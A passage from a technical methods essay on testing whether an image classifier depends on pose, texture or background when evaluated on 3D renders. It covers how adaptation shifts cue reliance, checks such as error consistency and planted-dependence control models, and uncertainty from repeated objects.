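| Painted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Edge maps raised the number of shape answers fourfold without improving robustness, and the most robust network gave fairly few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the greater use of shape was a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the claim that shape bias causes robustness as only a hypothesis. It finds that data augmentation affects shape bias much more than the type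 of network or the training objective does, so the tester's choice of textures for the adaptation set matters a great deal.

All these networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs, although the share of their answers that followed shape ranged from 11% to 55%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore can't show whether adaptation has changed the cue a network relies on, and neither can improved accuracy on renders.

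#### A dispute about the starting point

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that standard networks depended on texture in the first place. They point out that the images with conflicting cues kept fragments of outline in the "texture" and spread it over the background as well as the object. They also argue that a network may prefer one cue when two conflict, even if it doesn't need that cue in normal images.

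They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | Texture reduced | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
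| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods resemble the shuffling, which may have made the shuffled images familiar. Both studies found large changes in cue use after a change in training, but they disagree about what the original classifier used, so a tester who checks only one measure could get that wrong.

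### Details that the renders leave out

Free 3D models often lack realistic surfaces, and simple renders lack a room. Training on such images can teach a model to do without the missing detail, which makes the measured drop in performance too small if that detail is the factor under test. To study how earlier training affects the importance of missing details, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on renders with and without realistic textures and backgrounds and tested them on photographs. The detectors used AlexNet's features, either as learned on ImageNet or after fine-tuning on PASCAL photographs.

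| Training renders | ImageNet features | Features fine-tuned on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Real texture, real background | 18.9 | 28.9 |
| Grey object, white background | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| Grey object, real background | 11.6 | 25.2 |

Removing both texture and background lowered the average score by 1.8 points with the ImageNet features and raised it by 1.2 with the fine-tuned features. Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the task made the network largely insensitive to these details. But scores for individual classes changed much more than the averages. With the fine-tuned features, removing both details lowered the score for sheep from 40.4 to 8.3 and for cats from 26.1 to 6.6, but raised it for cars from 37.7 to 62.9. A tester who looks only at the average could miss how much texture and background matter for classes such as sheep.

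Missing details in the renders mattered more when the renders also trained the network's features. Peng and colleagues found that with fixed ImageNet features, grey backgrounds worked as well as coloured ones. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the renders, grey backgrounds gave much worse results, perhaps because the network became worse at recognizing objects in colour. They also fine-tuned on 775 renders of office objects and tested on product photographs from Amazon. Average precision was 46 with the 3D models' own textures and 33 with plain grey surfaces.

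When every class appears against the same plain white backdrop, the model learns nothing from rooms and may come to depend on them less. But it also sees no setting except white, so it may do worse on a mountain meadow for that reason alone. The accuracy drop can therefore understate or overstate the model's reliance on background, which is another reason to vary the ordinary rooms in the adaptation set.

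### A separate route for renders

A model trained on both photographs and renders may learn to tell them apart and treat them differently. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this in policies trained on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations of a robot pushing a T-shaped block to a marked position. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a policy's internal activations, to predict whether an input was real or simulated. At the observation embedding, the policy's internal summary of what the robot sees, the probes were right 100% of the time for all four policies. At the final activation, just before the output, they were right 74 to 93% of the time.

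The first figure is unsurprising, because simulated images look different from real ones. The second is more informative, since the last layers only need to produce a movement and could have discarded the information about whether an image was simulated. Wei and colleagues attribute its presence there to physics, because the simulated block slid differently from the real one, so the same image called for different pushes.

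A test of this explanation used two simulators, one standing in for reality, so that each difference could be removed exactly. When the physics differed, making the two simulators look identical lowered the success rate, and adding an input that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics was the same, making them look identical raised the success rate. A visual gap therefore helped only when the policy had to act differently in the two simulators.

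A classifier may benefit from treating photographs and renders differently, even though the correct label for a chair is "chair" in both, if a cue is informative in one kind of image and useless in the other. Suppose a kitchen makes "toaster" nine times as likely as "desk" in the photographs, while the adaptation renders put toasters and desks in random rooms. A classifier that can tell the two kinds of image apart then does best by using the room in photographs and ignoring it in renders. Its background drop on renders would be close to zero although it still depended on rooms in photographs, and testing it on photographs would show no change from the original classifier. The error lies entirely in the second bracket of the equation above.

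In a test of pose, a separate route for renders could make the drop too large, because the model would have learned that route from upright chairs alone. A result from Wei and colleagues suggests that this may be less of a problem. They took a policy trained on ten times as many simulated as real demonstrations and found the training examples closest to each movement it made. On the real robot, most of these examples were real, and simulated ones filled gaps in the real data. If a classifier worked the same way, it would handle a rendered overturned chair, which no adaptation render resembles, largely by what it had learned from photographs, and this is the behaviour the tester wants to measure. But applying a result from one block-pushing task to image classification is a large extrapolation.

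#### Separate treatment without a reason

Networks can also learn to treat images differently even when the task doesn't require it. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while the background colour varied at random. Although the colour had no bearing on the right action, plots of the last hidden layer showed clearly separate representations for a pink and a green background. The agents' estimates of future reward also varied with colour. Their standard deviation was 6.2, compared with 10.1 for agents trained only on white.

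In a second task, agents could cross a small grid by either of two equally good paths, and they also received a meaningless number, +5 or −5. Randomized agents took the same path for both numbers only 86% of the time. They solved the task either way, so training did not discourage the difference. A classifier has only one right answer per image, so its output can vary less in this way, though its internal features could still differ.

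Slaoui and colleagues reduced the problem by training on one background and adding a penalty to the loss:

λ ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

Here f(s) is the last hidden layer's response to a scene s, φ(s) is the same scene with another background colour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard deviation fell to 3.7, and agents trained with the penalty always took the same path in the grid. A tester could apply the penalty to pairs of renders of the same upright chair under different lamps. Pairing an upright chair with an overturned one would teach the model to ignore pose and make the drop too small.

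### Alignment that erases the factor

Aligning the features of renders with those of photographs can remove information about pose or background if unusual poses or backgrounds are common in the renders and rare in the photographs.

Suppose 1% of the chairs in the photographs are overturned, and the tester carelessly aligns a set of renders in which 50% are. One network feature is "up" for upright chairs and "down" for overturned ones. To match the photographs, the feature must be "up" in 99% of the renders, so it must change from "down" to "up" in 49 of every 50 overturned renders. If the classifier recognized 88% of upright chairs and 20% of overturned ones, and this feature alone caused the difference, then after alignment it recognizes about 87% of the overturned renders, and the factor drop shrinks from 68 points to about 1.

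Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind for class labels. Let ε_S and ε_T be a classifier's error rates on the two sets of images. Let d_Y be the distance between the sets' label distributions and d_Z the distance between their feature distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

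ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof relies on two facts. Predictions computed from the features can't differ between the two sets by more than the features do, and the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate. So if the true labels differ a lot between the sets but the features hardly differ, some predictions must be wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states that if the features are perfectly aligned and there is no error on the first set, the error on the second set exceeds half of d_Y².

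The same argument works for any yes-or-no property, including whether a chair is overturned. In the example above, d_Y² is about 0.28, so the error rates on photographs and renders of any pose detector that uses the aligned features must add up to at least 14%. Comparing the shares of overturned chairs directly gives a stronger bound of 49%, because the detector must label the same share of photographs and renders as overturned after alignment, but the true shares are 1% and 50%.

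Equal class proportions do not guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning after alignment either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the first set of inputs lies between −1 and 0 and the second between 1 and 2. Class 1 is the upper half of the first set and the lower half of the second, so the classes are equally common in both. The rule "class 1 if the input lies between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly. Alignment shifts both sets onto the range from 0 to 1, where their distributions match exactly. Class 1 is then the upper half of the range for one set and the lower half for the other, so any rule that is right about a point in one set is wrong about the same point in the other. Aligning only ordinary renders with photographs of the same classes is still much safer, but it may also change what a feature means.

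### Whether a small adaptation avoids these problems

Many of the experiments above trained for a long time or on very strange images. A small update that stops early might leave the model's cues largely intact, and several results support this. In PolaRiS, as noted, brief co-training made simulated scores a better guide to real ones than long co-training did, though a policy could keep its rank while changing its cues. When Zhao and colleagues aligned features between different sets of digit images, accuracy on the new set peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original set kept rising. When Peng and colleagues trained detectors without front views, performance fell less if only the final classifier was trained that way than if the network's features were too.

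Keeping photographs in the training data also seems to restrain the change. In the second stage of training, Mummadi and colleagues gave the edge maps a weight of 0.01 relative to the photographs. A smaller weight reduced the network's use of shape, while a larger one preserved it but lowered accuracy on photographs.

In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues found that even a small update can shift a network from texture toward shape. They trained only the scale and shift that each normalization layer applies to every feature, about 9,600 of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18, and froze everything else. After training on the painted photographs, the network's shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on 400 images with conflicting cues. On the 100 images whose texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, its texture answers fell from 39 to 13. The researchers infer that the network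 had already learned shape features from ordinary photographs but gave them little weight, so rescaling was enough to increase their influence.

The painted photographs made texture useless, however, and renders that keep each chair's own wood or fabric would not push the network so hard towards shape. The network first trained on edge maps, which already relied more on shape, changed less, from 193 shape answers to 222. The effect on cues therefore depends on which cues help to classify the adaptation images, as well as on the size of the update. If texture, background and pose are as informative about the class in those images as they are in the photographs, even a large update is less likely to change how much the network relies on them. A brief update on randomly textured chairs could still spoil a test of texture.

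## Checking the adapted model and attributing the remaining failures

Even a brief update on well-chosen renders can change which cues a classifier relies on, so the tester has to check the adapted model before attributing its failures to pose or to rendering.

In this invented example, a tester makes three adapted copies of a classifier trained on photographs. The first gets a linear probe on upright renders, the second gets full fine-tuning on the same renders, and the third gets fine-tuning on renders in all poses. The table gives accuracies on renders of 40 held-out chairs. Its last column is accuracy on overturned chairs divided by accuracy on upright ones.

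| Model | Upright | Overturned | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 20% | 42 | 32% |
| Linear probe, upright renders | 86% | 38% | 48 | 44% |
| Full fine-tuning, upright renders | 88% | 30% | 58 | 34% |
| Fine-tuning, all poses | 87% | 79% | 8 | 91% |

Whether the effect of pose grew or shrank after the probe depends on the scale. In percentage points it grew, because the drop in accuracy from upright to overturned chairs rose from 42 to 48. It also grew in odds. The odds of a correct answer were 6.5 times higher for upright chairs than for overturned ones in the original model, and 10 times higher after the probe. As a share of correct answers lost, the effect shrank from 68% to 56%. A tester who reports that adaptation reduced the effect of pose should therefore name the scale. On all three scales, a large effect remains after either adaptation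 on upright renders.

The last row shows that the network can learn to recognize overturned chairs in renders when trained on them, so the renders contain enough information and the network has enough capacity. It does not show what the original network relied on, because a classifier that depended entirely on upright poses and one that ignored pose could both end up with a drop near 8 points after this training. The row is still useful as a ceiling for the probe's accuracy. If training on all poses had raised accuracy on overturned chairs only to 45%, the probe's 38% would be weak evidence about pose, since the overturned renders might be hard to recognize.

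### The checks, in order

The checks are ordered from least to most effort. "Stop" means the tester should not attribute any failures yet, and should either change the adaptation or report the result as undecided.

| Check | Result that should stop the tester |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and per-image agreement with the original on photographs | Accuracy falls by more than a point or two, or agreement is clearly lower than after extra training on photographs alone |
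| Factor drop plotted against adaptation steps | The drop keeps changing after accuracy at ordinary values has levelled off |
| Linear probe against full fine-tuning | One leaves a large drop and the other almost none |
| A second adaptation set, at a different ordinary value | Either adapted model does much worse at the other's ordinary value |
| A factor the model should not depend on | A clear drop appears for that factor |
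| Control models | The procedure misses a planted dependence on pose, or reports one in a model trained on balanced poses |

#### Photographs

A model can be accurate on renders and still perform poorly on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrated this with a classifier trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and on real images with deliberately inverted labels. Choosing between models by their results on synthetic images alone would not have revealed its failure on real ones. The same study found that a neural network can tell real images from synthetic ones very easily, even when people can't, which makes this difference in accuracy possible.

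Equal accuracy on photographs is not enough either, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore measured error consistency, which asks how often two classifiers are right together or wrong together, and corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected from two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies. If the original is right on 90% of photographs and the probed copy on 89%, unrelated classifiers would agree on 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 81% of images. An agreement of 85% therefore gives only κ = 0.20, while 97% gives κ = 0.84. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is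 the share of answers that one of them in effect copies from the other.

Klein and colleagues also showed that κ can easily mislead. With 400 images, its 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and wider when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go. If adaptation cut accuracy on photographs from 90% to 75%, κ could not exceed 0.5 even if the adapted model kept every mistake of the original and added new ones. Klein and colleagues recommend a reference classifier that is right on half the images and wrong on the other half, because κ then measures copying regardless of the other classifier's accuracy. A tester with thousands of photographs can arrange this by drawing equal numbers that the original model got right and wrong.

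Any further training changes some answers, so the tester also needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. A sensible one is a sham adaptation, in which a copy of the original model trains for the same number of steps on photographs only. If κ is 0.84 for the adapted model and 0.86 for the sham, training on renders reduced agreement only slightly more than training on photographs did.

Most photographs show upright chairs, so this check doesn't cover overturned ones. Turning the photographs upside down is an easy way to extend it. This also inverts the room, so the images differ from photographs of overturned chairs in normal rooms. Still, a large difference between the original and adapted models on these images would show directly that adaptation had changed the reliance on pose.

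#### The drop at each step

The tester saves copies of the model during adaptation and measures both accuracies on each. Here are invented figures for the fine-tuned copy.

| Steps | Upright | Overturned | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 20% | 42 |
| 100 | 78% | 31% | 47 |
| 300 | 86% | 37% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 34% | 54 |
| 3,000 | 88% | 30% | 58 |

For the first 300 steps, what the network learns from upright chairs also helps with overturned ones. After that, accuracy rises 2 points on upright chairs but falls 7 on overturned ones. Fine-tuning therefore increased the drop from 49 to 58 points, and the tester should not count this increase against the original classifier.

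The model does best on overturned chairs at 300 steps, but the tester must not use that result to choose when to stop, so the tester should publish the whole accuracy curve. If accuracy on overturned chairs is still climbing when accuracy on upright ones levels off, the size of the drop depends on when the tester stopped, and the report should give a range.

Random seeds also matter, so the tester should repeat the adaptation with several, as Jain and colleagues did with their robot policies. They also started the trials of every saved policy from the same initial conditions. Similarly, a classifier should be tested on the same renders at every step.

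#### Two kinds of update

A large drop is harder to attribute to the adaptation method if it appears under both a linear probe and full fine-tuning. In the example, the drops are 48 and 58 points, so a pose effect remains under both methods, but its estimated size differs.

Disagreements of this size occur in real models. Ibrahim and colleagues measured pose drops after probing and after fine-tuning, and the two sets of drops have a correlation of about 0.7 across ten models, excluding MAE, whose probe hardly worked. Fine-tuning changed the drop by between -2 and +11 points. Testers comparing two classifiers should therefore adapt both in the same way and should not make much of a difference of a few points.

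If a drop of 8 points had remained with the probe and 48 with fine-tuning, feature distortion would probably explain the difference, and the probe would be the more reliable test. The reverse pattern is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on upright chairs might have strengthened features that work in any pose, or it might have added information about these renders that the original network lacked.

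#### A second ordinary value

Most factors have more than one common value. For example, people photograph chairs from both the front and the side, so the tester can adapt one copy of the model on front views and another on side views, then test each on both. The original model handles both views well on photographs, so if an adapted copy does worse on one view than the other on renders, adaptation probably caused the drop.

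Suppose the copy adapted on front views scores 86% on front views, 83% on side views and 38% on overturned chairs, and the other copy scores 84%, 85% and 36% on the same sets. Adaptation has then created a preference of only 1 to 3 points between front and side views. If the first copy had scored 64% on side views, adaptation would have created a 22-point drop where there should be almost none, and the 48-point drop for overturned chairs might contain a similar error.

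Front and side views are both upright, so this comparison could miss a new preference for upright objects. The tester can check for one with classes that have two ordinary poses. Bottles, for example, both stand and lie in photographs, so the tester can adapt on standing bottles only and test on lying ones. Ibrahim and colleagues kept one ordinary value per factor throughout, so they could not adapt on one ordinary value and test on another. That comparison would have been most useful for their background results.

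#### A factor that should not matter

For this check, the tester picks a property that demonstrably doesn't affect the original model's accuracy on photographs and puts it through the same procedure as pose. Whether an object faces left or right is a good choice, because standard training mirrors photographs at random. If the tester adapts a copy of the model only on chairs that face left, the copy should recognize chairs that face right almost as well. A drop of 15 points would mean that the procedure creates dependence on whatever it holds fixed, including pose.

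In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, ten of the eleven models lost about 4 points of accuracy or less when lighting colour changed after fine-tuning. MAE lost 14.6 points, compared with 2.4 after probing. MAE's much higher accuracy after fine-tuning explains part of the increase, but the loss also rose from 11% to 20% of its correct answers. Averaging the results over all eleven models would obscure MAE's larger loss.

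Training that makes a network less sensitive to one factor can also make it more sensitive to unrelated ones. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) trained a network to outline objects in rendered scenes and measured its sensitivity to six factors with the F statistic. F compares how much the network's error varies between a factor's values with how much it varies within each value. Sarkar then retrained the network with a penalty for responding to the background and the direction of the light. F fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle.

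The network had become nearly perfect despite the huge F. Its outlines overlapped the true ones by 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, up from 0.948. F measures only how the few remaining errors are distributed, so it can be huge even when the loss of accuracy is trivial. A tester should therefore judge the unrelated factor by how much it lowers accuracy and not by statistical significance alone.

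### Control models with a known answer

A procedure can pass all these checks and still fail to distinguish a classifier that depends on pose from one that doesn't. To test for this, the tester has to try the procedure on classifiers whose dependence on pose is already known. Two are enough to start, both with the same architecture as the classifier in question. The tester trains the planted model so that it depends on upright poses, and trains the balanced model on all poses equally.

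Photographs of overturned chairs are scarce, but any photograph can be rotated. The planted model can train on upright photographs, and the balanced model on the same photographs rotated to every angle. Turning held-out photographs upside down then gives each model's drop on photographs, which the render test is meant to estimate. The matching renders should show the whole scene upside down, because rotating a photograph does not reveal the underside of a chair. The table continues the invented example.

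| Control model | Photographs, upright | Photographs, upside down | Drop on photographs | Drop on renders after the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dependence on pose | 88% | 25% | 63 | 57 |
| Balanced poses | 85% | 82% | 3 | 7 |

The procedure detects the planted dependence and does not flag the balanced model, so the tester can take the 48-point drop in the classifier under test seriously. If the balanced model had dropped by 30 points on renders, the procedure would be producing false alarms. If the planted model had dropped by only 10, adaptation would be hiding real faults, and a small drop in any other classifier would not show that it was free of them.

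#### Planted shortcuts in published work

Researchers have planted shortcuts mostly to test methods that explain a network's answers by marking the influential parts of an image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple example in which a classifier learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". Its accuracy was 98% with the square and 63% without it, while the accuracy of a control model trained without the square barely changed. Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method, highlighted that corner in every image with the square, but also in 92% of images without it.

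The closest published match to a pair of control models comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Working with hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a model had learned this shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They called a model "spurious" if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

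Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on both normal and spurious models, comparing each explanation with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the dog photographs, explanations based on the network's gradients scored 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it, so testing only the first model would have made the method look successful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compared a model trained on contaminated data with one trained on clean data. More encouragingly, it found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model uses a planted signal.

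Adebayo and colleagues found that methods did much worse when the user did not know which signal to look for. A factor test is easier because the tester names the factor in advance.

Sarkar tested the audit on a model with planted faults, but not on a balanced model, which would have checked for false alarms. The task was to name simple shapes. In the training images, each shape always had its own horizontal positions, and most orientations were missing. The audit flagged both faults, but the F statistic was 45.9 for orientation and only 2.1 for position, although position perfectly predicted shape in training. It was 5.8 for size, which Sarkar had not biased. The position statistic was likely low because a position that favours one shape counts against another, so the effect mostly cancels in an average over shapes. The same could happen with pose if adaptation strengthens the link between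 lying down and bottles. The tester should therefore look at the drop for each class as well as the average.

#### Checking that the planting worked

Trying to plant a dependence in a model does not always work. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tried several ways of training networks to fail on chosen kinds of image, such as pictures containing both a square and a circle. Leaving those images out of training never produced the failure in 50 trials, because the networks handled the missing combinations anyway. Mislabeling all of the images worked every time. Mislabeling half of them worked in 36 of 50 trials, and mislabeling 30% worked in 5.

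Those images were simple drawings. With real photographs, even consistently wrong labels produced all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 attempts. Plumb and colleagues excluded the other 25 from their analysis. A tester should likewise discard any planted model that does not show a large drop on upside-down photographs. Missing poses do more harm in photographs than missing combinations did in the drawings, so training on upright photographs alone may well be enough to plant the failure, but the tester can't assume it.

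Mislabeling images plants a failure more reliably than leaving them out of training, but the failure is less natural. A network that has learned to call every overturned chair a table must be able to detect overturned chairs, whereas a network that has never seen one may fail only because the pose is unfamiliar. Adaptation could therefore affect the two networks differently. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted failures behave like naturally occurring ones.

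The strength of the planted dependence matters too, because a procedure that detects a 63-point dependence might miss one of 15 points. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared a suspect model with a baseline trained on balanced data, on tasks such as predicting hair colour in portraits where it was correlated with gender. Its measures changed with the strength of the correlation in the training data. A tester can do a similar check by training planted models with 0%, 5% and 20% of their photographs rotated, and confirming that the measured drop shrinks as the drop on photographs does.

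Another way to control the strength is to build the dependence directly into the classifier. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) combined existing classifiers into a biased face classifier, in which arched eyebrows affected an answer they should not, and then confirmed that its test showed the bias. For chairs, the tester could subtract a multiple of an "upside down" detector's score from the chair score. This dependence is exact, but a network did not learn it by itself.

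When the factor is viewing direction, the car renders of Madan and colleagues can serve as a template. A planted model can train on a few of their 25 combinations of car model and direction, and a balanced model on all 25. Both need the same total number of images, because otherwise a difference between them could come from the amount of data.

### Uncertainty when objects repeat

The accuracies in the example each come from 400 renders, ten of each of the 40 chairs. Renders of the same chair tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 renders carry less information than 400 different chairs would. Suppose that the correlation between two renders of one chair is 0.3. The design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance, is

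1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The effective sample size is 400 / 3.7, or about 108 renders. The standard error of the probe's 38% on overturned chairs is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 108), or 4.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 9 points either way, from 29% to 47%. Treating the renders as independent would give an interval of about 5 points either way, which is much too narrow.

Rendering the same chairs more times barely narrows the interval. With 100 renders of each chair, 4,000 in all, it would still be about 8 points either way. With 100 chairs and four renders of each, the total is again 400, but the interval shrinks to under 7 points. The tester should therefore look for more 3D models rather than make more renders.

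The drop is less certain than either accuracy. If the errors in the upright and overturned accuracies were independent, the probe's drop of 48 points would have an interval of about 11 points either way. The same chairs appear in both poses, so the true interval may be narrower. The simplest way to find it is the bootstrap, which Klein and colleagues used for κ, redrawing individual images at random with replacement and recalculating the statistic many times. With repeated objects, the tester should instead redraw whole chairs, keeping all of a chair's renders together across both poses and every model. The interval is the central 95% of the recalculated drops.

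The same calculation can test whether the probe and fine-tuning differ. On overturned chairs, the probe's accuracy is 38% and fine-tuning's is 30%. Without pairing, the interval around this 8-point difference extends about 13 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. Redrawing the same chairs for both might settle whether they differ. The fall from 37% to 30% during fine-tuning needs the same check before the tester attributes it to distorted features.

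### Attributing the failures

Suppose the probed copy passes every check. The original model failed on 80 of every 100 overturned renders, and the probed copy fails on 62. Adapting to renders therefore removed 18 failures, which the tester can attribute to rendering shift. The probed copy also fails on 14 of every 100 upright renders, so about 14 of the 62 failures would probably occur in any pose, because of hard objects or a rendering gap that the probe did not close. The remaining 48 are associated with the overturned pose.

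These figures are net, and the probe may have fixed 25 failures and caused 7 new ones, so the tester should also list which chairs changed. The split also depends on the method. The fine-tuned copy would divide the same 80 failures into 10, 12 and 58. The 48 points may also include a loss that rendering causes only for overturned chairs, which adapting on upright chairs can't remove. The table lists the conclusions that other results would support.

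| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| After adaptation on upright renders, accuracy on overturned chairs comes close to accuracy on upright ones, and all checks pass | The original's failures came mostly from rendering |
| A large drop remains after both the probe and fine-tuning, and all checks pass | The adapted model depends on pose, and the original probably does too |
| The drop is small after the probe and large after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning probably distorted the features; the probe is the better guide if the controls pass |
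| The drop is large after the probe and small after fine-tuning | Undecided |
| Accuracy on upright renders stays well below accuracy on photographs | Undecided, because adaptation did not close the rendering gap |
| The drop is small only after adaptation on all poses | The network can learn the poses; nothing follows about the original |
| Points and ratios move in opposite directions | The tester can't say whether adaptation reduced the effect |
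| Accuracy or agreement on photographs falls sharply | The findings concern the adapted model only |
| The procedure misses the planted dependence | Undecided if the drop is small |
| The procedure finds dependence in the balanced model | Undecided if the drop is large |
| The interval includes both a negligible and a serious drop | Undecided until the tester adds more objects |

### What to report

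A reader can't interpret a factor drop without knowing how the tester adapted the model. The report should state which weights changed, for how many steps, and what rule ended the training. It should also state how many 3D objects and renders of each class the adaptation data contained, which factor values counted as ordinary, how the nuisance settings varied, and whether photographs were included and with what weight. It should give both accuracies for the original and for every adapted copy, as well as the drops, so that readers can work out the ratio or the odds. Intervals should account for repeated objects. The report should include the results of the checks, even unfavourable ones, and the number of adaptations that the tester tried and abandoned.

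The conclusion should describe only the adapted model, which is the one the tester measured, unless the checks link it to the original. For the invented classifier, a fair statement would be: "After we retrained only the last layer on upright renders, the adapted classifier recognized 86% of upright chairs and 38% of overturned ones, a drop of 48 points (95% interval roughly 37 to 59). It agreed closely with the original on photographs, and the same procedure detected a planted dependence on pose and found none in a balanced model. We conclude that the original probably depends on upright poses too, but we have not tested it on photographs of overturned chairs."
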